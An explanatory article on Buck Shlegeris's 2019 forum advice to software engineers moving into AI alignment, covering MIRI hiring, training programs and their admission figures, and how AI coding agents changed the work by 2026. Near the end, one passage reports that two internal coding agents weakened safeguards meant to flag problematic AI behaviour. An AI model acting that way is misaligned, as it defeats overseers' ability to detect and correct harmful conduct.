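# Buck Shlegeris's 2019 advice to software engineers on moving into AI alignment

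## The 2019 question-and-answer session and the job market behind it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The field needs programmers as well as theorists, because researchers need software to test their ideas. In the late 2010s, a handful of small organisations were looking for programmers. Buck Shlegeris worked for one of these organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In November 2019, Shlegeris wrote a long public answer to the question of how talented software engineers could best use their skills, along with several shorter answers on retraining, self-study and hiring.

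Shlegeris gave the answers on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it, and some of them work on AI safety for that reason. The thread, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, was an "ask me anything" (AMA) session, in which one person takes readers' questions. Shlegeris posted the invitation on 15 November and set aside Tuesday 19 November for replies. The thread grew to 228 comments, and Shlegeris, short of time, eventually announced that they would answer only a few more questions.

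Shlegeris warned at the outset that nobody else at MIRI would check the replies, which would be candid and informal and give Shlegeris's own views, not the institute's. The career advice is therefore one recruiter's opinion, written quickly. Rob Bensinger copied the invitation the same day to LessWrong, a neighbouring forum on reasoning and AI, where nobody commented on it (*EA Forum AMA*, 2019).

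Shlegeris wrote over 12,000 words in the thread, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Most of the thread is not about careers. One very long exchange, mainly between other people, is about decision theory, particularly whether academic philosophers and AI safety researchers are asking the same question when they argue about what makes a choice rational. In another, about consciousness, Shlegeris attacked a theory that equates the pleasantness of an experience with a kind of mathematical symmetry, and its defenders replied at length.

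The advice to engineers takes up about 2,000 words. It starts with a short list of employers, then describes two strategies, becoming an extremely good programmer and becoming really useful to EA organisations (those that the movement largely staffs or funds). An appendix lists the projects Shlegeris had learned most from. In shorter replies elsewhere in the thread, Shlegeris explained why MIRI had hired fewer engineers than they had predicted, and discussed how to study for a job there, who could get a grant from MIRI's retraining program, and why capable people who came close to the field often went elsewhere. They were also unsure whether students of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, should attempt safety research straight away or become very good at machine learning first. In another reply they described their career, and an early exchange is about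 people who feel that this kind of advice leaves them out.

### An adviser who was also a recruiter

Shlegeris divided their time about equally between technical work and recruitment. The technical work was mathematics, and programs based on it, for research that MIRI did not publish by default. For recruitment, they conducted most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs and managed the retraining program. They also handled admissions to a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, where they taught classes and led discussions. That year they had also led a five-day road trip along the East Coast of the United States to meet EA groups and readers of the blog Slate Star Codex.

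Shlegeris was probably among the people best placed in 2019 to say what MIRI wanted in an engineer. When they wrote that small differences in competence made large differences to output there, they were describing a standard they applied to candidates and had raised since starting the work in late 2017. They had less evidence about other employers. They had spent a month at OpenAI and knew people at several organisations, but they had not interviewed candidates for those organisations or watched new engineers succeed and fail there.

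Shlegeris was also a recruiter telling potential recruits where to work. They acknowledged that their list of employers was somewhat biased towards the organisations they knew well, and that they felt awkward recommending preparation that would be useful at only one of them. Readers could do little to correct for the bias because MIRI kept most of the relevant research private. An engineer could learn which programming language the institute used and roughly what it hoped to achieve, but could not look at the work and judge whether it was worth joining.

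Personal taste may have mattered more than institutional loyalty. When asked what they would do if they were not at MIRI, Shlegeris said that a lot of AI safety research seemed to need expertise in machine learning, which was one of their least favourite kinds of engineering. The examples of excellent programming in the main answer fit that preference. They include compilers, data structures, web interfaces and the engine of a strategy game, while machine learning appears mainly as one item in a long list of things that a broadly educated engineer might know. The answer therefore offered less guidance to readers who wanted to run machine-learning experiments for a living.

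Shlegeris was also not certain that MIRI was the right place for them. When a questioner asked what they might see in 2040 as the big mistake of 2019, Shlegeris named two large gambles: believing that alignment might be very important within a couple of decades, and working on MIRI's approach to it instead of somebody else's. They said they went back and forth between thinking they should stop worrying and help MIRI as much as they could, and thinking they should spend more time checking whether its research directions were any good.

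### From Triplebyte to MIRI

Shlegeris began to program properly in 2012, as a first-year university student. They learned web development at App Academy, a coding school, spent a year at PayPal, and became the first engineer at Triplebyte, a start-up that assessed programmers for other companies. They were then "earning to give", which in EA means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The plan appealed to them less as they came to respect Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, more. By 2017 it seemed mostly obvious to Shlegeris that they should do something else.

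Shlegeris stayed at Triplebyte for some months anyway. Two prominent members of the movement had advised them to keep the job, advice that Shlegeris later called an obvious mistake and could not explain. In May MIRI advertised an internship for software engineers and offered Shlegeris a place, but accepting would have meant resigning. Triplebyte was doing well, and Shlegeris expected any later programming job to pay much less. A few months later they resigned without a permanent job lined up and began studying machine learning. They also volunteered as a technical interviewer for MIRI.

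MIRI then offered Shlegeris a full-time job, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, offered a month's trial working with him. Shlegeris chose the trial, mostly to learn how Christiano and his colleagues thought about AI and its risks. By their own account, Shlegeris was not great at the work, partly because they did not much like experimenting with machine learning. OpenAI did not offer them a job and told them to learn more and reapply if they wished, which Shlegeris thought was very reasonable. Shlegeris then accepted the job at MIRI.

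Shlegeris joined MIRI without a strong understanding of their own of why its research made sense. They had tried to assess the research by reading what people had written about it online, and later thought they had done so badly. They joined because they thought highly of MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and because they believed they could contribute more there than elsewhere, since they already knew functional programming (in which programs are built from mathematical functions) and could help with recruiting.

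Shlegeris later thought that several separate reasons had each been enough to justify leaving Triplebyte, and that they would have left much earlier if they had liked the company less. Their later advice about staying free to move seems to come from this experience. But Shlegeris was judging in hindsight, after things had gone well. They had a record as an early start-up engineer to fall back on, and by the time they went to OpenAI they already had an offer from MIRI, which evidently stayed open for the month, so the failed trial did them little harm. The same moves would have been much riskier for an engineer without a second offer, or without savings, and the two people who advised caution may have been thinking of someone in that position.

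### Three employers and a crowd of applicants

The OpenAI trial also shows how much the few employers in 2019 differed in the engineers they wanted. After some months of studying machine learning, the same programmer fell short at one organisation but was wanted at another. In the main answer, Shlegeris named three organisations that needed engineers, and each needed a different kind.

MIRI wanted people who could learn functional programming and some mathematics. *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2019) described the institute's goal as understanding how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems reliably at known goals, and said that a significant portion of its work was in Haskell, a functional language. Experience also helped with dependent types, which let a programmer state detailed facts about a program's data in a form that the computer can check. The institute invited applications from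 programmers who enjoyed hunting for the right abstraction, a more theoretical interest than most software jobs reward. It had a research team of about 20 and spent around $6 million a year. Its hires and job trials typically came out of the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, for which Shlegeris handled admissions. The workshops were free and lasted four and a half days. MIRI ran eight of them in 2019 and expected to run ten in 2020.

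OpenAI's safety team wanted research engineers, who build and run the software for machine-learning experiments, often alongside researchers who choose the questions. Shlegeris thought a working software engineer might need only a few months of training to become one. Shlegeris's own experience at OpenAI is a reason for some caution about that estimate, though part of the trouble was that they disliked the work, and a keener student might have done better in the same time.

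The third employer, Ought, was a small organisation that studied how to delegate hard questions to people and machines, largely by breaking each question into easier ones. Shlegeris listed one vacancy there, for an engineering lead. For other jobs, Shlegeris sent readers to the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good.

Shlegeris did not present the three names as a complete survey, but the market was certainly tight. One participant in the thread observed that many more people wanted to enter AI safety than the field could mentor and manage, and asked whether MIRI's strategy was to concentrate on the most promising. Shlegeris agreed that this was the strategy they worked on. They argued that experienced researchers did more good through their own research than by helping amateurs with theirs, and that enough very talented mathematicians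 and computer scientists became interested each year for the field to set a high standard. Shlegeris's advice to engineers was about how to meet a standard that they expected to stay high, in a field where a good applicant could not count on much help from the people already working in it.

Applicants also had to choose between organisations that disagreed about the problem itself. In the opening post, Shlegeris asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" would think their research direction misguided. Some groups also kept their arguments from one another. Shlegeris recalled a recent conversation with a safety researcher from another organisation in which each knew relevant things from their job that they could not share, and an engineer comparing MIRI with OpenAI from outside had less information than either of them.

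### Later posts and the reception of the advice

Shlegeris later left MIRI and became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, which the podcast Clearer Thinking described as an independent AI alignment research organisation. They led research there on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, although they had earlier ranked machine learning among their least favourite subjects. On their website, Shlegeris also listed themselves as a fund manager at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and included the AMA among their collected writings.

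The people who first publicised the session mostly focused on parts other than the career advice. MIRI's newsletter was the exception. Its editors gave three example topics from the thread and listed "advice for software engineers" first. Rohin Shah, who summarised new research each week in the Alignment Newsletter, chose six of Shlegeris's beliefs for issue no. 75, none of them from the career advice. The first was that Shlegeris would probably not work on AI safety if they put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) within 50 years below 30%. The rest were about alignment research and the disagreements among the people doing it.

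In its fundraising post, MIRI counted the AMA among the year's public writing but cited Shlegeris only on the institute's flat management structure, which it presented to donors as freedom from bureaucracy. In his reply about hiring, Shlegeris had given that structure as a reason for being choosy. With so few managers, engineers had to judge for themselves what to work on, and people who were excellent in other ways might not manage it.

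The influence of Shlegeris's answer is hard to trace after 2019. In 2022 Charlie Rogers-Smith published *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide for much the same readers, people who already knew the arguments for alignment work and were thinking of doing it themselves. The guide reached a wider public through *AI safety technical research*, a career review in which 80,000 Hours refers readers to it and thanks Rogers-Smith for his help. It is unclear how much the guide owes to Shlegeris's answer. The forum's list of posts and comments that link to the AMA has nine entries, the latest from July 2020, and does not include the guide.

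## Choosing an employer and learning what it needs

Shlegeris said the obvious first step was for engineers to work on important things at organisations that need engineers. It was harder to know what to study, because MIRI and OpenAI wanted such different skills. A year of preparation for one would probably do little to help an application to the other, so it made sense to choose an employer first.

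Engineers also had good reason to write to the employer before studying. Shlegeris gave out their work email address several times in the thread, offering to tell people whether they might plausibly fit in at MIRI and to talk to anyone thinking of changing jobs to prepare for working there. Preparation could take years, so even a discouraging reply could save an engineer a lot of wasted effort.

Shlegeris also worried that suitable people would rule themselves out. Before explaining why MIRI had become choosier, they asked readers not to be discouraged. Shlegeris wanted to hear even from people who thought themselves a bad fit, because MIRI's requirements might change and they would then want a list of candidates. They added that there was honour in applying for a job and not getting it, and that they felt warmly towards almost everyone they rejected.

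### The Haskell gamble

Shlegeris suggested that engineers who liked functional programming take a job using Haskell and gamble that MIRI would want to hire them once they were really good at it. One MIRI employee had worked in Haskell for a few years before joining, and Shlegeris said the experience was really helpful to him. Shlegeris repeated the suggestion in his reply about hiring, a little awkwardly because it suited only one employer. MIRI didn't require Haskell, though. It decided case by case and had hired people who didn't know the language.

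There were few jobs. In November 2018, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later, a questioner who could find only two new engineers, Edward Kmett and James Payor, asked what had happened. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had hired about five, about half his forecast, and had not yet announced some of them. The competition was also strong. Elsewhere in the thread, Shlegeris used Kmett, one of those hires, as an example of a programmer with exceptionally broad knowledge.

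Shlegeris gave several reasons for the shortfall. MIRI's engineers worked on abstract problems, which he thought widened the gap in output between the best programmers and the rest. The code used advanced Haskell features that helped people who understood them work quickly and correctly but hindered those who didn't. MIRI's flat management structure also gave it reason to be choosy. Part of the shortfall was only a delay, because MIRI had begun to offer more internships and trials before permanent jobs.

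An engineer who took a Haskell job for MIRI's sake was also betting that MIRI's research would last. Shlegeris acknowledged this risk when asked about the institute's secrecy. They thought that by not engaging with critics as much as it could, MIRI was probably increasing the chance that it was "barking completely up the wrong tree". They still considered the gamble worth taking, but they could see research that outsiders could not.

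In December 2020, thirteen months after the AMA, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* included a statement from Nate Soares that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The project, begun in 2017, was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Soares did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought progress was too slow given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

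The change of direction affected people who had specialised. MIRI explained that some staff were leaving because it was moving away from the research that particularly suited them. Others were trying to rescue the 2017 work or exploring something else. Shlegeris later discussed this period with Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. He recalled that by 2021 MIRI had more or less given up on its big project.

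MIRI's leaders have since moved even further from the work Shlegeris was recruiting for. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should try to enhance human cognition instead. An engineer who started a Haskell job after reading the AMA and needed three years to get really good would have been ready in late 2022, about two years after MIRI stopped concentrating on the 2017 research.

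A Haskell job pays a salary, and Shlegeris recommended it only to people who enjoyed that kind of programming, so the gamble was less reckless than it may sound. The main drawback was that it took time an engineer could have spent on machine learning, which more employers wanted. Engineers also got an early warning in December 2019, a month after the AMA, when MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 research but disappointment with its concrete results. An engineer who had just changed jobs with MIRI in mind would have had good reason to write to Shlegeris again.

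### A few months of machine learning

MIRI was already paying a few people to try the short machine learning training that Shlegeris had in mind for future research engineers. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for MIRI's retraining program, to provide stipends, structure and guidance to programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety. MIRI expected each person to need three to six months and believed stipends would make it easier for them to leave their jobs. In the AMA, Shlegeris described MIRI's grants to participants as paying for three months of study.

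The program was small and informal. People applied by emailing Shlegeris, who had met all three of the first recipients while recruiting for MIRI. Shlegeris wanted to fund people who were already mostly sure about working on AI safety, rather than people who just liked machine learning and might take an interest in safety later. Shlegeris would also consider a sceptic who was excited about machine learning and wanted to spend a few months engaging seriously with the arguments.

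By the time of the AMA, two recipients had finished and the third was still studying. The two who had finished had both replicated several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Replicating a paper means rebuilding its system from the published description and trying to get the same results. One of the two then got a job in AI safety. The other took a job in data science and hoped to work on AI safety later.

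These two cases are good evidence that a few months can be enough to learn the basic skills, at least for people a recruiter has already picked out. They are almost useless for estimating the chance of getting a job, because with one success in two attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to about 99%. The person who succeeded might also have found a job without the grant. Shlegeris's own month at OpenAI, which followed some months of study, had ended without an offer.

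### How an engineer could tell whether they were ready

*Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, an interview summary published in the same month as the AMA, gave a more detailed plan. Carey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours. He thought the standard for safety engineers was high, "but not insanely so". He also thought someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance of a research engineering job at a top industry lab, and someone with less prestigious experience had a fair chance of one at a top academic lab.

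Carey advised beginners to start by spending a month replicating a paper from the safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He said that this normally took one to six weeks of full-time work, and that anyone who took much longer probably needed to build up their skills before working in the field. Meanwhile, they could apply for internships at safety organisations or for a MIRI workshop. If that failed, they should look for ordinary machine-learning jobs, and after that consider a master's degree.

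People who were still stuck could spend three months replicating more papers and then apply again. Carey thought six months of building a public collection of replications was the right choice much more often than six months of mathematics. If none of this led to a reasonable job or a place on a good course, he suggested other useful software work or earning to give. Daniel Ziegler, who had moved from software engineering to OpenAI, agreed with the plan and added that it might also be worth writing rough implementations of several papers without trying to match their published performance.

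For most engineers this was probably better advice than the Haskell gamble. They could find out within weeks whether they were good at the work, and what they learned would help them get an ordinary job if safety organisations turned them down. Unlike Shlegeris, Carey also told people when to give up. He thought that studying alone and then joining a less orthodox organisation such as MIRI could work for very bright and mathematical people, but was riskier.

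In 2021 an engineer at Anthropic, an AI company with a focus on safety, proposed a quicker test, which was whether you could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine-learning library. The engineer wrote that anyone who could do this should apply to a safety team straight away, and that anyone who could get there with a month or two of effort was close. Candidates also needed something thoughtful to say about AI and the future.

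The engineer explained that safety research itself had changed. In 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with surprisingly broad abilities, and researchers could now experiment on a system with some of the problems they expected in more powerful ones. The experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and few people already in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining the field, and the company made no firm distinction between engineers and researchers.

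This encouraged strong programmers but gave everyone else little idea of how to improve. The engineer had planned a companion piece on how to reach the required level, but had found it much harder to write. One self-taught web developer replied that they had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety. They had repeatedly heard that the problem was an emergency, but had also got the message that they could not help unless they were among the very best programmers and could move to the San Francisco Bay Area.

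### Bootcamps and fellowships

Around the same time, Shlegeris was helping to set up a course for people who needed more than a test. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* advertised three weeks of teaching in January 2022, with all expenses paid. Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded App Academy, the coding school Shlegeris had attended. When he and Greenblatt discussed the connection in their podcast, Shlegeris said he had loved the energy of the school, where students worked extremely hard to change careers and someone nearby could usually help when a programmer got stuck.

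By then Shlegeris had also come to prefer a different way for beginners to study. In Redwood Research's May 2022 notice, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment bootcamp*, they explained that participants would build many small things in a planned order instead of replicating whole papers. Shlegeris thought people learned much faster this way because they found out sooner whether their code worked. The recipients of the retraining grants had replicated papers, and Carey had recommended doing so as the first step. Replication may still be the better test of whether someone is ready for a job, since they have to break the problem into manageable pieces themselves.

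The first MLAB had 28 participants, about two-thirds of whom were students who could not start a job immediately. Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and made an offer to a fourth participant, who chose a different EA job. Shlegeris later estimated that many participants, "maybe the majority", were working on AI safety, but added that a lot of them would have done so without MLAB. This is unsurprising, because about 70% of Shlegeris's motivation for the course was to help people who were already interested get safety jobs and do them better.

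Two later programs, ARENA and MATS, are now among the organised routes into the field. ARENA, a course in London, based its early curriculum partly on MLAB. MATS is a research fellowship that pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. Admission to all three programs has been competitive:

| Program | Applications | Places or offers | Share of applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MLAB, January 2022 | about 500 | 28 participants | 6% |
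| ARENA, January 2026 | about 370 | 34 offers | 9% |
| ARENA, May 2026 | 571 | 30 or 35 offers | 5–6% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 6% |

(ARENA's report on its May course gives two different figures for offers.)

ARENA teaches machine-learning skills for safety work to people who can already program. Its January 2026 course had 29 participants, seven of them software engineers. At the end, ARENA found that four were applying for specific safety jobs and another 24 were applying more generally or planning to. Of the 26 people who finished the May course, only one was working as a software engineer when they joined, although four had more than a year of professional experience. Eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

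Six of the May participants left with full-time safety jobs lined up, but ARENA acknowledged that all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of those processes had come about because the participants were at ARENA or in the shared office that hosted it. Those two were the only direct evidence in the job figures on the last day of the course that ARENA had improved anyone's prospects. More may have followed, since people rarely find jobs within five weeks.

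The evidence that people learn faster at ARENA is somewhat better, though it comes from their own guesses. Participants in both courses, which took four or five weeks, estimated that they would have needed more than nine to learn the material alone. One participant said that the main benefit, more than speed, was the structure and motivation to study at all. An engineer who has already replicated a paper on their own may therefore gain less from the teaching than from the people they meet.

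MATS is harder to enter for someone whose only strength is software engineering. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that in 2026 MATS scored applicants for experimental work 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. General software engineering therefore made up only 10.5% of the total score (0.35 × 0.30). Some early research experience would help a great deal with admission.

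When MATS advertised its summer 2026 fellowship, it said that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort were at AI safety organisations, but the survey's written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. Only 123 people responded, and MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Alumni who explained how MATS had helped them mentioned a stronger résumé almost as often as better skills.

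An earlier follow-up was less encouraging. In 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, many as independent researchers, and three (17%) had no job. Most had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety team and did so, though one took a technical job outside safety at such a company. Some alumni of other cohorts also moved into work that makes AI systems more capable. In a 2024 MATS survey, two described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

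All these programs choose people who already have good prospects, so their alumni would do well on average even if the teaching were worthless. A better test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Experienced engineers may also have an advantage that the programs cannot provide. Many fellows in the 2024 extension worried that leading AI companies asked for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering experience, which they did not have.

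## Becoming a stronger programmer

A course can teach the basics of machine learning in a few weeks. Shlegeris also recommended a much slower plan, which they called Strategy 1: become an extremely good software engineer or computer scientist. (They lumped the two together.)

A questioner asked whether the point of becoming a stronger programmer was to be more useful to EA organisations or something else, such as earning more to give away. Shlegeris replied that some EA jobs for software engineers, such as engineering at AI safety research organisations, had an extremely high skill ceiling. Shlegeris thought that even engineers who were already really good should try to become much better if they worked at a safety organisation. MIRI was raising its standard for new engineers because of the same belief.

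### An admired friend

Shlegeris explained what they meant by describing a friend whom they considered an exceptional engineer. The friend had extremely broad knowledge, including machine learning, cryptography, computer graphics, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should), physics and biology. When programming a game, he could notice that a method from a completely different field would solve his problem better.

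The friend had also worked in many areas, including web programming, data science, distributed systems, and GPU programming. He had solved many kinds of theoretical problems too, from designing data structures to reasoning about abstract machines.

The last skill on Shlegeris's list, which is harder to learn from a textbook, is the ability of really good engineers to take an ill-defined problem, search for a clear understanding of it, turn that into code, and then find their foolish mistakes. Coding matters here because it is easy to talk about a vague idea for an hour without noticing that it is vague, but a programmer has to decide what the idea means to write it as instructions. Shlegeris did not think they were as good at this as their friend, but said they had improved a lot by attempting many such problems.

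### Ways to practise

Shlegeris wrote "I don't really know" about how to become a stronger programmer, but offered some ideas. The main one was to write many different types of program from scratch. Shlegeris had recently spent a couple of hours writing the core of an engine for a real-time strategy game and thought they had learned something useful. Professional programmers mostly extend their employer's existing software and rarely start from scratch, so Shlegeris suggested writing new programs in one's spare time and using the day job to get experience of large projects.

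Shlegeris also recommended learning several disciplines and finding colleagues who program well. In a separate reply about critical thinking, Shlegeris said their judgement had improved a lot from spending time around people with good judgement, including at Triplebyte and MIRI.

Shlegeris also suggested learning about a subject and then investigating it by programming. They were studying population genetics and thinking of writing a library for coalescent theory, which traces the genes in a sample of individuals back to their common ancestors. They expected the library to need some interesting algorithms and thought writing it would be good practice at finding the key facts in an unfamiliar subject.

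Shlegeris thought people early in their careers, especially those at university, should plausibly do the programming that excited them most, even if other kinds seemed more relevant to EA. This is in some tension with the need to pick an employer before studying for a job there. A student who pursues an interest in compilers may become a superb engineer and still have to learn machine learning from scratch. The advice makes most sense for someone several years away from applying, who can't know what employers will want by then and will probably work harder at something they enjoy.

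### Eight years of projects

Shlegeris ended the answer with a list of the experiences that had taught them the most since 2012. Many of the projects were not especially hard, and Shlegeris said they would have suited an undergraduate course. Doing them without a course was harder, because Shlegeris had no guidance on which design decisions were reasonable or when an approach was not going to work. Shlegeris believed this difficulty made the projects so instructive.

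The clearest case is a compiler Shlegeris wrote to translate C, a common programming language, into assembly, the low-level instructions of a processor. A processor does its arithmetic in a small number of storage slots called registers, so the compiler has to assign each value to a slot. Shlegeris took a long time to realise that this step should come later, which a textbook would have explained in a paragraph. The compiler could first produce an intermediate version with any number of named values, and then fit those values into the registers.

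Another program took a description of a circuit of batteries and resistors and calculated the current through each part and the voltage drop across it. Shlegeris didn't say what they had learned from it, but anyone writing such a program has to turn the circuit into simultaneous equations, using the rules that the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it and that the voltages around any loop add up to zero. Shlegeris also took a textbook proof that two ways of describing patterns in text are equivalent and translated it into Haskell.

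Shlegeris learned the most at Triplebyte from building a screen that let staff quickly compose structured emails. Shlegeris came up with the idea, thought the first design "kind of sucked", and found rewriting it very helpful. They found that complicated interfaces needed more design work than the routine programming behind them. At MIRI, they were learning more Haskell, how to design good abstractions and, more recently, how to make code run fast.

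By contrast, Shlegeris said they had learned "basically nothing useful" in their year at PayPal, but did not explain why. They said they had opinions about how to choose a job that teaches a lot of programming and might write them up. Including them would have helped readers decide where to work.

### A million parcels

Shlegeris also listed two versions of a program that searched among data structures, the ways programs store information. The first version embarrassed Shlegeris. For the second, they worked hard to understand what data structures are and how they connect to each other. For example, they had to understand how fast a program runs when it keeps the same data in two structures at once.

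Suppose a delivery company has 1,000,000 parcels, each with a tracking number and a deadline. It stores them in a balanced search tree, ordered by tracking number. Each step down the tree rules out about half of the remaining parcels, so finding one takes about 20 steps (2^20 is 1,048,576). The company also stores the parcels in a heap, a looser kind of tree in which no parcel has an earlier deadline than the one above it. The most urgent parcel is always at the top, so finding it takes one step.

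The program might have to look at all 1,000,000 parcels to find a tracking number in the heap or the earliest deadline in the tree. With both structures, it can use the faster one for each search. But it also has to add each new parcel to both, which takes up to about 20 steps in the tree and another 20 in the heap.

Removing a parcel also means changing both the tree and the heap. The program can find the parcel in the tree in about 20 steps, but it also needs the parcel's position in the heap. Shlegeris's example therefore included pointers, which record where the matching entry in the other structure is. The program can follow the pointer and repair the heap in about 20 more steps instead of searching the whole heap.

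If a list sorted by deadline replaces the heap, with the parcels stored side by side in memory, the most urgent parcel is still easy to find because it comes first. But adding a parcel more urgent than all the others means moving every other parcel along by one place, which takes 1,000,000 moves in the list as well as 20 steps in the tree. If the number of parcels doubles, the list needs another 1,000,000 moves and the tree needs one more step. The tree adds so little to the total that a programmer who wants to know how the work grows can count only the larger of the two.

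Shlegeris added that the right answer is the least upper bound rather than the maximum. The difference appears when the two running times depend on different quantities. Suppose the company replaces the tree with a structure that stores each address letter by letter, so that adding an address takes one step per letter however many parcels there are. With *n* parcels and *k* letters, adding a parcel takes up to *n* moves in the sorted list and *k* steps in the address structure. The larger number is *n* for a large company, but *k* for a courier with 20 parcels and 50-letter addresses.

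Neither formula is always larger, so the programmer can't choose one as the maximum. The programmer needs the smallest growth rate that covers both, which is *n* + *k*. For any particular company, the larger number would give nearly the same answer, since *n* + *k* is at most twice as big. The product *n* × *k* also covers both but is far too pessimistic. With 1,000,000 parcels and 50-letter addresses, it allows for 50,000,000 steps when 1,000,050 would be enough.

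Shlegeris said that the basic rule for reads and writes felt obvious once they wrote it down, but not before they had worked out exactly what question interested them. Someone who read the rule in a book would know it just as well, but wouldn't have practiced finding the question.

The evidence for Strategy 1 is thin. It consists of one programmer's memories and the example of one friend they admired. The friend may know so many fields because he learns unusually fast, so an ordinary engineer who copied his breadth might not become as good. Shlegeris did not compare him with excellent programmers who had specialised. Another participant strongly agreed that some of the best engineers they had met had very broad knowledge, but this was also an impression.

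Shlegeris's list has a similar problem. Beginners learn from almost anything, and several of the projects date from Shlegeris's first years of programming. But their time at PayPal also came fairly early, so inexperience alone can't explain what they learned from the projects. The contrast makes it plausible that people learn more when they have to design something than when they work on someone else's design.

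### When AI agents write the code

In 2019 an engineer who wanted a compiler or an email editor had to find or write one. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses the company's coding agent, Codex, which can inspect files, run commands and change code by itself. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

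The agents still fail often, and more at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 they completed without help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating more suitable tasks. The widest gap in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) is between monitoring training runs for problems, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, and writing the code that runs finished models for users, where they succeeded 25% of the time.

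Code of that kind often has to run across many computers and graphics processors, and Shlegeris listed experience with both. For now, a broad and experienced engineer probably has more to offer on the difficult systems than on routine work. Researchers still value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That is a reason for concern for an engineer whose main strength is writing ordinary code quickly.

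Researchers in the same study complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's main models, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

Safety work is a particular reason to keep people who can read code closely. EconoTimes reported that in October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A supervisor who can't follow what an agent has changed would have to trust another program to catch harmful changes. OpenAI also measured a 77% rise in contributions to safety and alignment between January and September, which it attributed partly to new hires and to staff moving into the area. It was therefore still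 putting more people on the problem even as the use of agents spread.

Choosing what to program may not be a safer skill than programming, because agents have improved quickly at part of that too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning problems. The same coding agent carried out every experiment, whether a model or a person had proposed it. The standard was the best attempt by 24 human experts, with at least two assigned to each problem. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, measured by the computing time needed to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

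Everyone in the main test received a fixed problem and a clear score to improve, which removes much of the difficulty that Shlegeris's friend handled so well. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems. The models' efficiency roughly halved, but with so few problems, the drop could have been chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so it is unclear whether people would have coped better.

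The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An engineer can learn the habit of checking for noise in weeks, and it is useful for supervising agents.

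There was less support for the idea that people are still more original than models. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to label 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component, but they found none among the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts combined existing methods. The best submissions did not borrow surprising ideas from distant fields, which Shlegeris's friend could do, so the test provides little evidence about how useful that ability is.

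### Learning with an assistant

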